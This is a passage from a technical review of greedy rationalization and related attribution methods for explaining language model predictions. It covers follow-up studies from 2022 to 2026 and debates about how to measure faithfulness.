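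Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human-provided correct answers to test faithfulness, since these reflect what people think a model should do. By that standard, the test with the irrelevant sentence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 may use the nightmare to predict the capital of Japan even though it is irrelevant. Checking that the top prediction stays the same without the sentence only partly rules this out, because the probabilities may still change.

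They give this advice because they think a method should explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones. The Lambada scores exclude every passage that GPT-2 got wrong, and the prompts with an irrelevant sentence exclude every case where that sentence changed the prediction. Someone debugging a model would be most interested in those cases.

Vafa and colleagues did not test whether the model still makes its prediction when the rationale is removed. DeYoung and colleagues measure this as comprehensiveness, the fall in the prediction's probability after the removal. A short sufficient rationale may score poorly on this measure. If a text names Japan twice, for example, the search needs only one of the mentions, and the model can predict "Tokyo" from the other. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly distinguishes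 compact evidence that is sufficient from broad evidence that is comprehensive, and warns that standard metrics can be unfair to some methods. Researchers still have no agreed test of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes its validation as an open problem because different indirect measures can lead to different conclusions.

The choice of comparison methods also limits the results. All six rank tokens by gradients or attention, and none deletes words and reruns the model, as leave-one-out, LIME and the backward search of Carter and colleagues do. Vafa and colleagues also did not try trimming the six methods' rationales by dropping each token that proved unnecessary. Averaged attention found good words early, so trimming might have removed much of the difference in length.

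## How the method was used, tested and criticised from 2022 to 2026

In *CAREER*, Vafa, Palikot and colleagues (2022) applied greedy rationalization to sequences of jobs instead of words. They trained a small transformer on the résumés of 23.7 million Americans, with one occupation listed per year, and then fine-tuned it on much smaller surveys, which represent the population better. Given a person's history, the model predicts the next year's occupation.

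One person in a US household survey later became a biological technician. CAREER ranked that job first among the possible moves, while two simpler models ranked it 37th and 40th. The greedy search found that CAREER needed only three entries in the person's history to make this prediction: animal caretaker, engineering technician and student.

Most people keep the same job from one year to the next, so the model's top prediction is almost always the current job. The researchers therefore changed the search to explain the second-ranked prediction instead. The search stopped when the selected jobs gave the same second-ranked prediction as the full history. The resulting rationale shows why the model predicts a particular new job if the person moves, but not whether it predicts a move.

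They also replaced word dropout with "job dropout". During fine-tuning, they removed a random number of jobs from the history half the time. Training converged quickly, and the model did about as well on full histories as before.

This single example illustrates the method but does not test it. The researchers did not compare the rationale with any other explanation, and nobody knows independently which jobs the model used. They kept the example simple by using a version of the model that was given only jobs and years. They also altered the real job history slightly to protect the person's privacy.

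### Zhao and Shan's objections

Fine-tuning with job dropout took little compute because CAREER has only 5.6 million parameters. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, consider this kind of fine-tuning prohibitive for large language models. They add that the resulting rationale may describe the fine-tuned model's reasoning instead of the original model's. They also object that a rationale only separates important tokens from unimportant ones, without showing how important each token is, so rationales are hard to compare with the scores from other methods.

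The objection about degrees of importance is the weakest, because the greedy search selects tokens in order and so ranks those in the rationale, though not those it leaves out.

The objection about the original model is harder to answer. In 2021, Vafa and colleagues ran the search on GPT-2 without fine-tuning, but the rationales were almost twice as long as with fine-tuning and included the irrelevant sentence more often. Those rationales describe the original model, but they partly describe how it reacts to gaps in a text, which is of little use to someone who wants to understand its prediction from a complete text.

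ReAGent, Zhao and Shan's own method, avoids fine-tuning by never leaving a gap. It replaces a random 30% of the context with words from RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words, and measures the effect on the predicted token yₜ:

Δp = p(yₜ | original context) − p(yₜ | altered context)

Each replaced token gains ln((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)) points, and every other token loses the same amount. Suppose the probability of "Tokyo" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when ReAGent replaces "Japan" and nine other words. All ten gain 1.1 points, but over many random draws "Japan" will be among the replaced words whenever the probability falls sharply, so it ends up with a higher total than the other nine. ReAGent stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still find yₜ among the model's top three predictions. This is a looser version of sufficiency that replaces the other words instead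 of removing them.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven feature attribution methods on six models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent had the best average faithfulness score in 17 of 18 comparisons. But the scores have a problem similar to the one with missing words, because Zhao and Shan computed them by randomly setting parts of the tokens' embeddings to zero, and none of the six models had learned to handle such inputs.

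### The irrelevant sentence again, at equal length

Zhao and Shan tested greedy rationalization on only one model, the 354-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium, because of the cost of fine-tuning. They repeated the 2021 test with the irrelevant sentence, but made every method's rationale the same length as the greedy rationale for the same prompt, whereas in 2021 each method had added tokens until its rationale was sufficient.

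| Method | Rationales with the key word | Rationales with nothing from the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 100% | 66.7% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% |
| Averaged attention | 93.6% | 70.7% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% |
| Last-layer attention | 89.8% | 74.5% |
| Gradients × embeddings | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% |

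In the 2021 test on the same size of GPT-2, greedy rationalization avoided the irrelevant sentence about twice as often as the best competing method. When the rationales were equally long, four methods avoided it more often than greedy rationalization. This supports the earlier estimate that most of greedy rationalization's advantage came from its shorter rationales.

However, a rationale cut to a fixed length may no longer be sufficient. Attention rollout scores best at avoiding the irrelevant sentence, but it includes the key word only about a third of the time, and without "Japan" the remaining words provide little basis for predicting "Tokyo". A method that always chose the first few words of the prompt would avoid the irrelevant sentence every time without explaining the prediction.

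Zhao and Shan acknowledge that using the greedy search's own length may favor it. It does so for the key word, since the other methods have fewer chances to include that word. But the other methods also have fewer chances to include the irrelevant sentence, which helps them in the last column.

No method beat greedy rationalization on both measures. ReAGent's results were nearly the same as those of averaged attention, which requires only one run of the model. The test had at most 149 prompts per model, so the gap of about four percentage points between ReAGent and greedy rationalization amounts to roughly six prompts.

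### Retrain the model or rewrite the text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual a text is to a model after words are removed or replaced. They used Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters, on sentences from film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences.

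For an off-the-shelf version of Gemma-2b, erasing the words that an attribution method ranked highest made between 20% and 81% of the sentences unnatural, depending on the method. Replacing those words with a mask symbol made at least 93% unnatural. For a version that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had fine-tuned to classify the reviews, the figure was never above 2.3%. But they fine-tuned it on complete reviews, so the low figure shows only that the model had become insensitive to erased or masked words. It doesn't show that the model could predict correctly from incomplete text, which is what word dropout is meant to teach it.

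One solution is to train the model on incomplete inputs, as Vafa and colleagues did. Hase, Xie and Bansal also argued for this in their 2021 paper, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. According to Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, the three were concerned that explanations from unfamiliar inputs may reflect a model's prior tendencies more than the features it learned to use, so users misinterpret them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh object that the extra training is expensive and not always practical.

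They instead replace words so that the text stays natural. They first mask the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest. A second language model, the editor, then fills the gaps with words meant to change the classifier's answer. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. They consider an attribution method more faithful if the editor can change the answer with fewer replacements.

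With the off-the-shelf model, the three editors made between 1% and 11% of the sentences unnatural, far fewer than masking did. The editors also largely agreed on which attribution methods were best, while erasing and masking gave inconsistent rankings. On news articles, however, no attribution method consistently beat a random choice of words for the off-the-shelf model. All these experiments were on classification, so they are only indirect evidence about explaining next-word predictions.

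Replacing a word also changes what the explanation means. If "Korea" replaces "Japan", the model may predict "Seoul", which shows how it responds to a different country, not what it would predict without the country's name. If the replacement model fills in "Japan" again from the surrounding words, the prediction doesn't change and the word looks unimportant.

A replacement also fills a gap in only one way, chosen by a different model, while the exact prediction averages over every way to fill it. Word dropout is meant to approximate that average but changes the model, so neither approach gives the original model's exact prediction.

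Zhao and Shan's results also cast doubt on whether natural replacements make explanations more faithful. When they replaced words with random ones from the vocabulary, which makes the text much less natural, ReAGent needed more than 3,000 steps on average, compared with fewer than 400 with RoBERTa's words. But the random words gave higher scores on two measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness (on all six models) and sufficiency (on four).

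### How far back does a model need to look?

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, also looked for a small part of the context that is enough for a prediction, but considered only the most recent tokens. They define the minimal context length as the smallest ℓ for which the model, given only the last ℓ tokens, assigns the correct next token a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of any other token.

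They do not cite the 2021 paper, but the two ideas are closely related. The last ℓ tokens are one possible subset of the context, so the smallest sufficient rationale is never longer than the minimal context length and can be much shorter. In the test prompt, a block of recent tokens that reaches back to "Japan" must include the entire sentence about the nightmare, which a rationale can skip. Considering only blocks of recent tokens makes the search much easier, since a context of 1,000 tokens has only 1,000 of them.

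Vakilian and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on news, stories, government reports and other texts. For contexts of up to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The researchers counted only correct, confident predictions, so the share for all predictions could differ.

They also tried a stricter standard, which required the short context to give nearly the same probabilities as the full context for all possible next tokens. Far more predictions then needed a long context, and some needed almost the full context. Similarly, a rationale from the greedy search can preserve the model's first choice while losing much of the information behind the other probabilities.

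### Tracing whole answers

Greedy rationalization explains one token at a time, but someone reading a chatbot's answer may want to know which document or part of the prompt the answer came from. Researchers call this task context attribution. ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, works much like LIME but mainly scores whole sentences.

In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted to trace individual words in an answer, such as names and numbers. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that token is added to a group of other tokens, taken over all possible groups, with each group size weighted equally.

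The rule works well for words that matter only together. In the earlier example, the probability of "computer" is 0.01 with only "his", 0.03 with "hard" added, 0.04 with "drive" added and 0.60 with both. If "hard" and "drive" are the only players, "hard" adds 0.02 when it comes first and 0.56 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.29. The value of "drive" is 0.30, and the two values add up to the whole increase of 0.59.

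Computing such values directly would require running the language model on every subset. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the model with a simple lookup. For each token in the answer, the lookup finds the places in the source text where the preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token, and checks whether the same token comes next. Only source tokens identical to the answer token can have a positive value, so "Japan" could never have a positive value for "Tokyo".

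This makes TokenShapley good at finding the source of a copied word but poor at explaining an inference. On a dataset of answers that quote several passages, it found the right passage for 92.5% of the marked words with Llama 3, while a method that compares the model's internal representations found it for 83.9%. On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the summary became. TokenShapley did worse on this test than ContextCite with 64 samples, although ContextCite directly optimizes that measure. Xiao and colleagues neither cite nor test greedy rationalization.

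Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, cite the method but do not test it. They group it with methods that score the prompt's influence on each generated token and add up the scores. These sums miss any influence that passes through text the model wrote earlier, such as an intermediate step in a calculation. A greedy rationale can include words from that earlier text, as the translation experiments showed, but it doesn't trace them back to the prompt.

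Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, follows these indirect paths. It scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each new one, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt. Suppose an answer gets 30% of its influence from the first sentence of the prompt and 70% from an intermediate step, which depends equally on the second and third sentences. The three sentences then receive 30%, 35% and 35% of the influence.

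On math problems with irrelevant sentences added, CAGE spread its scores more evenly over the relevant sentences than the simpler sums did in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in every comparison when Walker and Ewetz replaced the highest-ranked sentences with end-of-text markers and measured the effect on the answer. But because of those markers, the doubts about unnatural inputs apply to these tests as well.

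Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out another difficulty in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. If a model has already learned what a document says, removing a relevant passage may not change the output. The passage then gets a low score even though it supports the answer, and a user could mistake it for irrelevant text.

To test this, they compared models before and after fine-tuning on cybersecurity documents. They applied four context attribution methods, including ContextCite and TokenShapley but not greedy rationalization. With Llama 3, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. None of the methods reliably showed whether information had come from the context or from the model's training.

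Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank a passage the same way in both cases, because the passage supports the answer either way. But if the model no longer depends on the passage, a low score accurately describes its behavior. Greedy rationalization would have the same ambiguity. If the model could answer from memory given only the question, the rationale could leave out the document entirely. It would correctly show what the model needed, but it wouldn't show readers where to check the answer.

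### Explanations from inside the model

All these methods relate a model's output to its input. Mechanistic interpretability instead examines a network's weights and internal activity to study the computations in between. For the prompt about Japan, a rationale identifies the words that lead to "Tokyo", while a mechanistic explanation would describe how the network combines the country with the word "capital" to produce that answer.

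Walker and Ewetz list mechanistic interpretability as a separate approach and say that CAGE does not directly interpret the model's internal computation. Greedy rationalization does not either, so two models could have the same rationales even if they process the words in completely different ways.

Vafa's later work moved from explaining single predictions to testing whether models have learned the structure of a domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and new co-authors examined, among other cases, whether a model trained on taxi routes had learned a coherent street map. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined whether models trained on planetary orbits had learned the underlying laws of motion.
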